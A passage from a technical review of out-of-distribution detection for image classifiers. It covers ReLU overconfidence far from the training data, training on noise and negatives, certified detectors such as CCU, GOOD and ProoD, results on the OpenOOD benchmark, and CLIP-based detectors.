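| 6 (a negative) | 0 | tie | 50.0% |
| 7 | −1 | cat | 73.1% |
| 10 | −4 | cat | 98.2% |
| 16 | −10 | cat | 99.995% |

The classifier recognises the dog and gives the negative a perfectly even output, so the uncertainty loss is at its minimum. But the lead falls from 4 at the dog to 0 at the negative and keeps falling beyond it, so the classifier confidently labels distant inputs on the dogs' side as cats. Adding max(0, x − 6) to the formula would keep the lead at zero from x = 6 onwards, but the loss doesn't require this, because the negative fixes the lead only at x = 6. Even a slope of 0.01 beyond that point would bring the confidence back to 98.2% by x = 406.

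Dividing the logits by a constant only delays the rise in confidence as inputs move away from the training data. Combining several networks doesn't solve the problem either. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves that other common measures of uncertainty, including some that combine several ReLU networks, also settle at fixed values far from the data.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with *radial basis function* networks, which compute their logits from the distances to the training points xᵢ:

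zₖ = Σᵢ wₖᵢ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

Far from every training point all the exponentials vanish, so every logit approaches 0 and every class gets 1/K. Hein and colleagues also calculated how far is far enough. All the probabilities are within ε of 1/K once the distance r to the nearest training point satisfies

r² ≥ (1/γ) · ln(A / ln(1 + Kε))

where A is the largest total difference between the weights of two classes. With ten classes, γ = 1 and A = 100, every probability is between 9% and 11% at distances above 2.64.

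### What the theorem means for images

Pixel values have a limited range, usually written as 0 to 1, so an image can't be scaled up forever and the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Hein and colleagues tested how much protection this gives. They multiplied images of random noise until an ordinary classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1 for CIFAR-10, and then set every pixel value above 1 back to 1. The classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of the resulting images. A factor of 8.1 pushes about seven in eight values to the maximum and leaves the picture mostly white, but a camera could produce something similar.

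More ordinary changes to the inputs often make classifiers less confident instead. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on eight datasets of images and text. As the inputs became less like the training data, the classifiers' outputs moved towards the class frequencies in training, which are the best guess for a network that ignores its input. The features of unusual inputs pointed in directions that the later layers hardly responded to, so the constants in those layers largely determined the output.

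This is consistent with the theorem, which covers inputs multiplied by a growing number, not rotated digits or sketches in place of photographs. Kang and colleagues studied covariate shift rather than unknown classes, and found exceptions such as adversarial inputs. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) notes that people often overstate the scope of results like this theorem, which concern ReLU networks.

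### Negatives at the edge and the reject class

Vernekar and colleagues showed that high confidence can return at finite distances from the training data. Their familiar data were two round clouds of points, centred at (−10, 0) and (10, 0) with a standard deviation of 1. They trained a ReLU network with negatives close around the clouds and tested it on points spread over a square from −50 to 50. With the uncertainty loss, the network was highly confident at many distant points, but it rejected the distant points when trained with the same negatives in a reject class. Results were similar with different numbers of hidden units or input dimensions, and with sigmoid activations, although fewer points had high confidence with the sigmoid.

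The theorem also applies to a network with a reject class, since it is just another class. But Vernekar and colleagues point out that growing confidence is what we want if the reject class has the highest rate in every unbounded region. The example with a single input number shows why this might happen. Suppose the dog score is 4 above the reject score at x = 2 and 4 below it at x = 6. If the line continues, the dog score is 12 below at x = 10. A reject class therefore works far from the data if the trend between the data and the negatives continues, whereas the uncertainty loss works there only if the difference between class scores shrinks to exactly zero and stays there.

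Vernekar and colleagues say they can't guarantee this outcome. In a region without negatives, the cat logit could rise faster than the reject class's. The argument therefore depends on having negatives on every side of the data, which is easy in two dimensions but hard in 3,072. When they spread the negatives over the whole square, the uncertainty loss and the reject class both worked, and neither was clearly better. Their case for a reject class therefore applies only when all the negatives lie at the edge of the data.

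### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues proposed two ways to lower confidence on images without changing the network. The first trains the classifier to give every class equal probability on noise. Half of each training batch is noise, made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixel values at random, then blurring the result and restoring its contrast. The loss on each noise image is ln p_c, where p_c is the probability of the most likely class. Like the uncertainty loss, it is lowest when all classes are equally probable, but its gradient with respect to the largest logit is only 1 − p_c. For a three-class negative with logits (4, 0, 0), that gradient is 0.035, compared with 0.63 for the uncertainty loss.

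The difference seems to matter little in practice. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with both losses on real negatives from Tiny Images. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 91.8% with the logarithm of the confidence and 92.4% with the uncertainty loss.

The second method, *adversarial confidence enhancing training* (ACET), looks for the worst image near each noise image. It may change every pixel value by up to 0.3, and it takes 40 small steps in the direction that raises the confidence. The classifier then trains on the image it reaches. These are the CIFAR-10 results, with a stronger search of 200 steps for the test on adversarial noise:

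| Test images | Confidence: plain | Noise | ACET | AUROC: plain | Noise | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% | – | – | – |
| noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 82.7% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| adversarial noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 99.9% |
| SVHN house numbers | 80.0% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 85.0% | 97.8% | 98.1% |
| LSUN classrooms | 73.8% | 73.5% | 74.5% | 87.2% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
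| CIFAR-100 | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% | 85.6% | 85.0% | 85.2% |

Training on noise alone worked perfectly on noise but gave almost no protection against a search for high-confidence inputs near the noise. ACET fixed this without reducing accuracy. Neither method helped with photographs of classrooms or with CIFAR-100. The uncertainty did extend to images of house numbers, perhaps because these images are often blurry and lack detail, like the smoothed noise.

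The theorem also applies to networks trained with ACET. On CIFAR-10, scaled-up noise still reached 99.9% confidence, though the median scaling factor needed was 45.3, compared with 8.1 for the plain classifier. When Hein and colleagues clipped the scaled images to the allowed pixel range, the ACET classifier had more than 95% confidence on 3.4% of them, compared with 99.9% for the plain classifier. For a classifier of house numbers trained with ACET, the share was still 50.2%.

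### Changing the network

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a different architecture could remove the problem entirely. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* introduced one, called Certified Certain Uncertainty (CCU). CCU models the density of the familiar images and the density of the negatives, each as a sum of 100 Gaussians. It calculates p(in|x), the probability that x is familiar, from these densities, whereas an ordinary classifier has to learn it from its negatives. CCU then mixes the class probabilities with 1/K, using p(in|x) to set the proportions.

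Training keeps every Gaussian for the negatives at least twice as wide as the widest one for the familiar images. Wider Gaussians fall off more slowly, so far from the data the density of negatives is always much higher, and the confidence approaches 1/K. For example, suppose each density is a single one-dimensional Gaussian centred at 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for familiar images and 2 for negatives. If the two are equally common, the probability that an input is familiar, p(in|x), is 67% at the centre, 31% at a distance of 2 and about three in a million at a distance of 6.

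The densities also give an upper limit on CCU's confidence within a certain distance of an input. For each of 200 images of random noise, the researchers found the largest surrounding ball in which CCU's confidence was guaranteed to stay below 11%. They then searched these balls for images on which other CIFAR-10 classifiers were more confident than on a typical familiar image. They found one in every ball for the plain classifier, Outlier Exposure and Lee and colleagues' GAN method, but none for ACET. On CIFAR-100, ACET failed in 3.5% of the balls. The test favours CCU, because its guarantee determined the size of the balls, but it shows that low confidence on a noise image is weak evidence of low confidence on nearby images.

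CCU raises the error rate slightly on CIFAR-10, from 5.6% for a plain classifier to 5.8%, and more on CIFAR-100, from 23.3% to 25.9%. Its main limitation is that a few Gaussians describe photographs poorly. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the guarantee gave no useful bound for small changes to real photographs. An attack that changed each pixel value by at most 0.01 lowered CCU's AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 93.0% to 23.3%.

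A cheaper change gives a weaker guarantee. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, replace the weights of the last layer with a Gaussian distribution, which they can estimate after ordinary training. With two classes, mean weights μ, covariance Σ and features f, the averaged prediction is approximately the sigmoid of

μ · f / √(1 + (π/8) fᵀΣf)

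Scaling up the features raises the top and bottom of this fraction at the same rate, so the fraction approaches a finite limit. With one feature, a mean weight of 1 and a variance of 0.25, the confidence can't exceed 96%, and with a variance of 1 it can't exceed 83%. The predicted classes don't change, but confidence on distant inputs can stay well above 50%. Raising the variance further would also lower the confidence on familiar inputs. The proof covers only two classes, although experiments with more classes gave similar results.

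### Guarantees around real photographs

Bitterwolf and colleagues used *interval bound propagation* to certify low confidence near photographs. It starts with a range for each pixel value and calculates the range of every unit's output, layer by layer. If a unit computes max(0, 2a − 3b + 1), with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output is between 0.9 and 1.9. The ranges for the last layer limit how far one logit can exceed another, and therefore how high the confidence can be.

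The calculated ranges are often too wide, because the method treats units as independent even when they share inputs. It would give a − a a range from −0.2 to 0.2, although the answer is always zero. Training therefore has to make the ranges narrow. The 2020 method is called GOOD, for Guaranteed Out-Of-distribution Detection, and is unrelated to the 2025 diffusion method of the same name. On each negative it lowers

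ln(B²/2 + 1)

where B is the upper limit on the gap between any two logits. The logarithm keeps the loss manageable early in training, when B is enormous.

Tiny Images, the source of the negatives, still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Training for low confidence around every negative also lowered confidence on CIFAR-10 images, and the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was 70.0%, compared with 84.3% for the plain classifier. Bitterwolf and colleagues got 85.6% by bounding the confidence only around the easiest 80% of negatives in each batch and using the ordinary loss, which gives no guarantee, on the rest.

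Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, moved the guarantee into a separate binary detector. Their system, ProoD, combines a small certified detector with a normal classifier through the same mixture as CCU. Since no class probability exceeds 1, the confidence is at most

1/K + (1 − 1/K) · p(in|x)

If the detector guarantees that p(in|x) stays below 20% around an image, the confidence with ten classes can't exceed 28%, whatever the classifier does.

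The detector also prevents high confidence far from the training data. Its last layer has only negative weights, and the ReLU units that feed it can't go below zero. As an input is scaled up, any unit that keeps growing lowers the detector's output, so p(in|x) falls to zero and the confidence approaches 1/K. Vernekar and colleagues hoped that the reject class would solve this problem, whereas the detector provably does if at least one of those units keeps growing. Meinke and colleagues found that this condition held in every case they checked.

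The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 classifiers on house numbers, with OpenImages as negatives. The attack may change each pixel value by up to 0.01. The guaranteed AUROC uses the calculated upper limit on confidence for each unfamiliar image, so the true worst-case AUROC lies between the last two columns. A guaranteed AUROC of zero means that the method has no useful limit.

| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | AUROC under attack | Guaranteed AUROC |
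|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0% | 93.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.9% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ACET | 93.4% | 99.3% | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GOOD (80% of negatives) | 87.4% | 90.8% | 76.8% | 43.4% |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |

Outlier Exposure performs excellently on unaltered images, but hardly visible changes to them are enough to undo that result. ACET had kept an AUROC of 88.0% under attack in the 2020 experiments with Tiny Images, but Meinke and colleagues found that its training sometimes produced almost no robustness. GOOD resisted the attack best but was much less accurate, and a version for CIFAR-100 never reached 25% accuracy.

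ProoD matches Outlier Exposure in accuracy and in detecting unaltered outliers, but its guarantee is modest. For a CIFAR-100 classifier, the guaranteed AUROC on house numbers was only 19.7%. Meinke and colleagues also found that no existing method, including theirs, could guarantee a useful FPR95. The guarantee only limits how much small changes to a given image can raise the classifier's confidence. It doesn't stop the detector from mistaking an unaltered fox for a familiar animal, and how often that happens still depends on the negatives.

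Other methods limit how fast the output can change. *Robust One-Class Classification with Signed Distance Function using 1-Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2023) uses networks whose output can't change by more than the distance the input moves. If an input scores 0.3 below the threshold, no change smaller than 0.3 can get it accepted. The method trains on negatives sampled close to the familiar data, as Lee and colleagues recommended. It separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs but doesn't assign the familiar ones to classes.

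*Randomized smoothing* works with any classifier. It averages the outputs over many noisy copies of an image, and this average can change only gradually. Franco, Korth and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Denoised Smoothing for Certified and Adversarial Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, derived a limit on the averaged confidence near an image:

p + √(2/π) · Φ⁻¹(p)

Here p is the averaged confidence on the image itself, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For p = 60% the limit is 80%, but for p = 70% it is 112%, which is no restriction because confidence can't exceed 100%. When p is 50% or less, the formula doesn't apply, and Franco and colleagues set the score to 0. An unfamiliar image with an averaged confidence of 45% therefore counts as safely rejected even though it has no certificate. This makes their guaranteed AUROC of 89.0% for CIFAR-10 much weaker than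 it sounds, and not comparable with ProoD's. The calculation also needs 10,000 noisy copies of each image and has a small chance of being wrong.

Their full system, DISTRO, adds a diffusion model to ProoD that removes noise from each image before classification. Averaged over several OOD datasets, DISTRO's AUROC under attack was 83.2%, compared with 64.2% for ProoD. Without an attack, both scored 98.7%. When they retrained both systems with the same type of network and the same negatives, the gap under attack shrank, with DISTRO at 71.7% and ProoD at 64.6%. Some of the gap may also reflect weaker attacks, since Franco and colleagues note that the randomness of the diffusion step makes standard attacks much less effective.

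## Failures close to the known classes, and results on shared benchmarks

The choice of negatives strongly affects whether a detector trained to recognize dogs but not foxes mistakes a fox for a dog. The negatives may cover too few kinds of image, some may show a known class, or they may differ from images of the known classes in some trivial way that the classifier learns instead of their content. Shared benchmarks fix the negatives and the test images in advance, which lets researchers compare training on negatives with detectors that need none.

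### Negatives with too little variety

Hendrycks and colleagues tested how many kinds of negative a CIFAR-10 classifier needs by taking negatives from 10, 30 or 50 classes of CIFAR-100. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve (AUPR), with unfamiliar images as the positive class. There was one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones, so guessing would score about 17%. The classifier scored 78.5% with ten classes of negatives and 85.1% with thirty, but only 85.3% with fifty. In their main experiment, a classifier trained without negatives scored 59.2% and one trained with negatives from Tiny Images scored 90.5%, though these averages may cover slightly different test sets from the CIFAR-100 results.

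Each extra class also added 500 images, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Two other results separate these effects better. Using all of CIFAR-10 as negatives (50,000 images in ten classes) hardly improved a CIFAR-100 classifier. But when Hendrycks and colleagues cut Tiny Images down to 50,000 examples, detection was almost as good as with the full dataset.

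Varied negatives can help a classifier detect inputs that don't resemble them. Training a house-number classifier with Tiny Images as negatives reduced the share of house numbers it wrongly flagged as unfamiliar from 11.4% to 0.3%, with the threshold set each time to catch 95% of emojis. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave more weight to difficult negatives, detection improved on the hardest unfamiliar inputs but got slightly worse on noise.

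In an extreme case of narrow negatives, Li and colleagues trained a classifier to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the reject class. It rejected bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice. Li and colleagues attribute this to hamsters and mice being closer to the known classes. However, they measured closeness between class names rather than images, so "mouse" may have counted as close to "keyboard".

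Very few negatives can be enough if the familiar data are simple. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2022) treated one ImageNet class as familiar and the others as unfamiliar. A binary detector trained with only 256 random images as negatives beat the best earlier methods. Using a single well-chosen image as the only negative gave an AUROC of 79.3%, although a developer may not know which image to choose.

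The detectors needed more negatives when the familiar data combined many classes, as most classifiers' training data do. Training on ordinary photographs also helped them little with textures or manufacturing defects. A damaged screw, for example, differs from a good one in small details that random photographs don't show.

### Shortcuts

Adding noise to familiar images is an easy way to make negatives. When Hendrycks and colleagues tried this, the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other unfamiliar inputs. Recognising the noise was enough to lower the loss, so the classifier didn't need to learn anything about what the images showed. The resizing artefacts misled the detectors of Bitterwolf and colleagues in the same way.

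Networks can also learn shortcuts from text. Hendrycks and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences as negatives for classifiers of newsgroup posts, questions and film reviews. Detection improved significantly when they first processed the sentences to look more like the familiar text. They think that without this step, the network could use superficial cues to tell the two sources apart. With the processed sentences, AUROC for the film-review classifier rose from 61.6% to 89.3%. Replacing Wikipedia with books from Project Gutenberg gave 90.1%, so the choice of source mattered little in this case.

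### Negatives that show a known class

A generator trained only on familiar images tends to produce more of them, and the rules for picking out unfamiliar ones are imperfect, so some familiar images end up among the negatives. *Out-of-distribution Detection Learning with Unreliable Out-of-distribution Sources* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2023) calls this *mistaken generation*. If a generated horse ends up among the negatives of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the uncertainty loss lowers the classifier's confidence on real horses. In the paper's tests, FPR95 rose with the share of such negatives.

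Instead of trying to filter these images out, Zheng and colleagues use generated images to build a practice task, with its own familiar and unfamiliar images. Their method, called ATOL, works like this:

1. Pick one point for each class in the space of codes that the generator turns into images. Codes very close to a class's point produce practice images with that label. Codes away from all the points produce practice negatives.
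2. Train the generator with an extra loss that makes distant codes produce distant images, so that the two sets of practice images don't overlap.
3. Train the classifier on the real images and the practice images with their labels, and use the uncertainty loss on the practice negatives.
4. At the same time, pull the features of each practice image towards those of real images with the same label and away from those of other classes.

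The practice images labelled "horse" needn't look like horses, because Zheng and colleagues choose the points without fitting them to real data. The last step connects the practice task to the real one. Training separates the practice negatives from the practice images of each class, so if those images have the same features as real images, the negatives must also have different features from real images.

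Zheng and colleagues prove a version of this argument, assuming that the classifier fully learns the practice task and that the practice and real features match. These assumptions exclude the worst case, in which a practice negative is identical to a real photograph of a horse and no network can be uncertain about one and confident about the other. ATOL can therefore help only when the generated images differ from real ones in a way the network can detect.

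The table gives average FPR95 in percent, in the usual convention:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' GAN | 55.6 | 76.7 | 85.5 |
| Sricharan and Srivastava's GAN | 31.6 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Vernekar and colleagues' boundary negatives | 26.7 | 73.5 | 72.5 |
| ATOL | 14.7 | 55.2 | 51.8 |

ATOL clearly outperforms the older methods, but it isn't clear that this is because it repairs mistaken generation. With an untrained generator, which is very unlikely to produce a known class such as horse, ATOL's FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 20.8%, still lower than any other method in the table. Without the feature-matching loss in step 4, FPR95 on CIFAR-100 rose from 55.1% to 74.2%, about the same as with Vernekar and colleagues' negatives. That loss may help by itself, since it also groups images by class, but none of the variants Zheng and colleagues compared used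 it without generated negatives.

The CIFAR averages come from tests on house numbers, textures and scenes, which look nothing like the known classes. They don't measure how well ATOL rejects an unknown animal, such as a fox, that resembles a known class. Generated negatives that accidentally show known classes should do the most harm in such cases.

Real negatives have this problem too, because large web collections contain images of the known classes. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sorts such a collection during training by energy score, using two thresholds set from the scores of the labelled images. Images above the upper threshold join the training data under their predicted labels, images below the lower one become negatives, and the method discards the rest. Earlier methods sorted every image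 into one of the two groups.

Discarding doubtful images should make both groups purer. But the method sorts images by the classifier's own scores, so a picture of a fox that the classifier confidently labels a dog could be added to the training data as a dog. Training on it would then reinforce the kind of mistake that negatives are meant to correct.

### Cleaning the test sets

Some test sets meant to contain only unfamiliar classes also include images of known classes, which distorts the results. If a tenth of the images show known classes, a perfect detector with its threshold set to accept 95% of known-class images will accept 95% of that tenth. Its FPR95 is then 9.5% instead of zero, and its AUROC is 95% instead of 100%. A detector that only recognises the style of the test set could score higher than the perfect one.

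Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *OpenOOD v1.5*, a shared benchmark that addresses this problem. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images from the CIFAR tests because they overlapped with the known classes. They also left out the resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, which have obvious artefacts that make them trivial to detect. Zheng and colleagues include the resized LSUN images in their CIFAR averages.

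Overlap is harder to avoid with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), one of the test sets for ImageNet, contains 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and other researchers selected by hand in 2023.

OpenOOD also uses separate classes for negatives, validation and testing. In its first version, the negatives shared classes with the test images, which turned detection into ordinary classification. The new negatives for CIFAR start from the 800 ImageNet classes that aren't in Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues removed 203 of these because they were related to CIFAR's classes, leaving 597. Another benchmark, ImageNet-200, uses 200 ImageNet classes as the known ones and the other 800 as negatives.

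For CIFAR-10, the near test sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far test sets are digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. For ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues grouped the test sets by how hard they were for existing detectors, so the "near" sets are hard to detect but not necessarily similar to the known classes.

### Near and far results

These are the AUROC figures from OpenOOD v1.5, in percent, averaged over three training runs. The first three rows use an ordinary classifier. The relative distance score compares an image's distance from the nearest class average with its distance from the average of all the training data.

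| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain confidence | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 | 83.3 | 90.1 |
| Energy score | 87.6 | 91.2 | 80.9 | 79.8 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| Relative distance | 89.8 | 92.2 | 80.2 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 88.1 |
| Gaussian features (*VOS*) | 87.7 | 90.8 | 80.9 | 81.3 | 82.5 | 91.0 |
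| OpenGAN | 53.7 | 54.6 | 66.0 | 67.9 | 59.8 | 73.2 |
| Outlier Exposure | 94.8 | 96.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.8 | 89.0 |

Outlier Exposure has the best near result on all three benchmarks. Its far results are more mixed, and on ImageNet-200 it does slightly worse than plain confidence. Zhang and colleagues say it scores high on near CIFAR-100 because its negatives are similar to Tiny ImageNet, since both consist of ImageNet photographs. The negatives look much less like digits or textures.

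Bitterwolf and colleagues had found the opposite pattern when they used OpenImages as negatives. Detection improved greatly on far inputs but hardly at all on CIFAR-100 images. The two results are consistent if a test image's similarity to the negatives matters more than its similarity to the known classes. So part of the advantage on near inputs in OpenOOD may come from taking the negatives and test images from the same source.

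Generated negatives do much worse on these tests than in the papers that introduced them. The Gaussian features of *VOS* give almost the same AUROC as the energy score of a plain classifier, except for a gain of about 1.5 points on the CIFAR-100 far tests. OpenGAN performs close to chance on CIFAR-10, and its result on the far tests there has a standard deviation of 15.5 points between runs. The 97.3% that Kong and Ramanan reported for OpenGAN on a split of CIFAR-10 relied on using the test classes to choose a checkpoint, which OpenOOD doesn't allow.

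The nearest-neighbour features of Tao and colleagues did better on some tests. On ImageNet-200, they scored 94.5% on far inputs, more than four points above plain confidence, but 79.4% on near inputs, about four points below it. They also scored below plain confidence on CIFAR-100's near tests, at 78.4%.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test Outlier Exposure with all 1,000 ImageNet classes because they couldn't easily find negatives that didn't overlap with the test images. They also lacked the computing power to train the two feature-sampling methods. The best results came from ASH, a score that removes many of a plain classifier's feature values and rescales the rest. It reached 78.2% on near inputs and 95.7% on far ones, compared with 76.0% and 85.2% for plain confidence. Training the classifier on more heavily altered copies of its images raised ASH's near result to 82.2%.

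However, ASH scored 75.3% on CIFAR-10's near tests, far below plain confidence, and did much worse on transformers than on the ResNet-50 used for these figures.

The official leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), ranks methods separately on six benchmarks. Wizwand's *near ood detection*, a web page that collects published results, still lists Outlier Exposure first in 2026 for near inputs on CIFAR-10 and for the average of the three benchmarks in the table. Its Outlier Exposure figures are the ones from 2023, so the page isn't evidence that anyone has repeated the test. On ImageNet-200, it lists a newer method, RankOOD, first with 85.3%, half a point above Outlier Exposure.

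Two of the six benchmarks are harder because they also include known classes in unfamiliar conditions, such as blurred photographs and drawings, which the detector should accept. On ImageNet, including these images lowered the AUROC of plain confidence from 76.0% to 60.8% on near inputs and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far inputs. Most other detectors also lost more than ten points on near inputs, so they were partly detecting unusual conditions rather than unknown classes.

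### Whether accuracy predicts detection

Vaze and colleagues reported in 2022 that classifiers with higher accuracy on known classes were also better at open-set recognition. If this always held, developers could improve detection by training more accurate classifiers, without any negatives. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) reports that other researchers found a similar link for the plain confidence score. But Wang and colleagues later found a negative correlation between accuracy and detection in large-scale tests.

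The earlier studies compared networks of different types and sizes, so it is hard to tell whether accuracy itself made the difference. Krumpl and colleagues instead collected 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in training method. They tested 21 detection scores on these networks, using eight sets of unfamiliar images.

AUROC rose with accuracy up to about 76%, the accuracy of the standard ResNet-50, and then fell slightly. The rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match in order and 0 for no relation, was 0.38 below that point, −0.08 above it, and 0.04 over all the networks. Above 76%, then, accuracy barely predicts detection. Most of the less accurate networks had undergone adversarial training, so the rise below 76% may be partly because such training harms both accuracy and detection.

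The decline also varied by score, from large for ReAct, which caps feature values, to negligible for some others. Krumpl and colleagues link the decline to training methods such as MixUp, which blends pairs of images and their labels. These methods raise accuracy but compress the features and narrow the range of the largest logits, so the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

*Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Xiong, Xu and Yao, 2025) found the same problem in torchvision, a widely used library of trained networks. Later versions of its networks are more accurate but significantly worse at detection. In OpenOOD v1.5, two transformers with about 81% accuracy on ImageNet were also not noticeably better at detection than a ResNet-50 with 76%.

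These results mean that a fair test of negatives has to use the same training recipe with and without them. Otherwise, a change in the recipe could account for the difference. The results don't refute the finding of Vaze and colleagues for the networks they tested.

### Whether detectors answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that no score or training recipe can solve the basic problem, because a classifier needn't learn the features that distinguish unknown classes from known ones. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. A score based on distances in feature space had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing, because the network gave dogs and cats similar features.

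Li and colleagues tested how much information the features of an ImageNet network contain for separating familiar from unfamiliar images. They trained a linear classifier on the features and gave it labelled examples of both, which a real detector doesn't have. The classifier still couldn't fully separate them. Even with the largest network they tried, a version of DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of images, its AUROC on a hard test set was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, but the test shows this only for linear detectors. A more flexible detector might find a difference in the same features that a linear one misses.

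The useful features also vary from one kind of unfamiliar image to another. Li and colleagues computed the distance score from only the feature directions that worked best for detecting a particular set of unfamiliar images. This raised AUROC by more than ten points on average, but directions chosen for one set made detection worse on others.

Their evidence from language is less convincing. They used a network that classifies the relation between two sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. It accepted more than 95% of the sentence pairs from another dataset, SNLI, which they count as a failure. But SNLI has the same three labels, so a good classifier should arguably accept its pairs.

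Li and colleagues also tested Outlier Exposure on CIFAR-10 with OpenOOD's negatives. It improved detection on most tests with unknown classes but not on handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than ten points on familiar classes in unusual conditions. They explain that the loss teaches the network to be uncertain about a wide range of images, including some that it could have classified correctly. The drop in accuracy can be small on ordinary CIFAR-10 images. With the same negatives and the same type of network, Zhang and colleagues measured a fall from 95.1% to 94.6%.

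One reply to the general argument is that a detector can work well even if it doesn't measure exactly the right thing. Outlier Exposure's AUROC of 94.8% on near inputs for CIFAR-10 is useful if future inputs resemble the test images. Li and colleagues accept that existing detectors sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, so the disagreement is about whether those results will carry over to other inputs.

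Their criticism of density models also gives a reason to use negatives. Suppose familiar inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while unfamiliar ones have mean 2 and the same spread. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the inputs 1 and −1 the same density, so it can't rank one as more suspicious. Yet 1 is equally likely under both distributions, while −1 is about 55 times as likely under the familiar one. Telling them apart requires an assumption about what unfamiliar inputs look like, which negatives supply.

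Li and colleagues make a similar concession in their conclusion. They call a class for "anything else" the most natural solution, provided its examples represent the inputs the system will meet. They doubt developers can meet this condition in areas such as autonomous driving, where each unexpected input may be different. They also recommend pretraining on many classes, which gives a network more features.

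### Detectors built on vision-language models

Vision-language models such as CLIP go furthest in this direction, because they learn from images and captions covering a huge range of subjects. Liznerski and colleagues used CLIP as a detector without any further training. They compared each image with two captions, "a photo of a dog" (or whichever class was familiar) and "a photo of something". If c₁ and c₂ are the image's cosine similarities to the two captions, the score for being unfamiliar is

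exp(100 c₂) / (exp(100 c₁) + exp(100 c₂))

If a dog image has similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 to the two captions, its score is about 5%. A fox image with similarities of 0.23 and 0.24 scores 73%. The second caption serves much the same purpose as a set of negatives, but it is text. In their tests with one familiar class, this detector beat the best earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet without using training images from either.

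The results with many known classes are less clear. Zhang and colleagues compared CLIP with an ordinary ImageNet classifier using the same type of network. CLIP was much better on far inputs but had no clear advantage on near ones. They suggest CLIP might do better with scores designed for it, since most existing scores don't work with its text-based classifier. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions, beat the ordinary classifier on both near and far inputs once they trained a final layer for it. Extensive pretraining therefore seems to help even without language.

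By 2026, versions of CLIP with learned prompts had very high published scores on far inputs. These methods replace part of a caption such as "a photo of a" with numbers adjusted during training. Wizwand's *far ood detection* lists such methods first on four common test sets, with AUROC from 96.3% on textures to 98.5% on photographs of species. Comparisons with other detectors on that page are uncertain because the results come from different papers and the networks had different pretraining. For near inputs, the methods listed first on CIFAR and ImageNet-200 aren't prompt-based versions of CLIP.

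As with Stable Diffusion, CLIP's training data may already have covered the supposedly unknown classes. Liznerski and colleagues raise this concern, but note that CLIP's developers found only a small average drop in performance after removing images that overlapped with the test data. But removing particular photographs of foxes still leaves all the others. Detecting a fox then only requires noticing that it isn't on the list of known classes, which is easier than recognising something the model has never seen.
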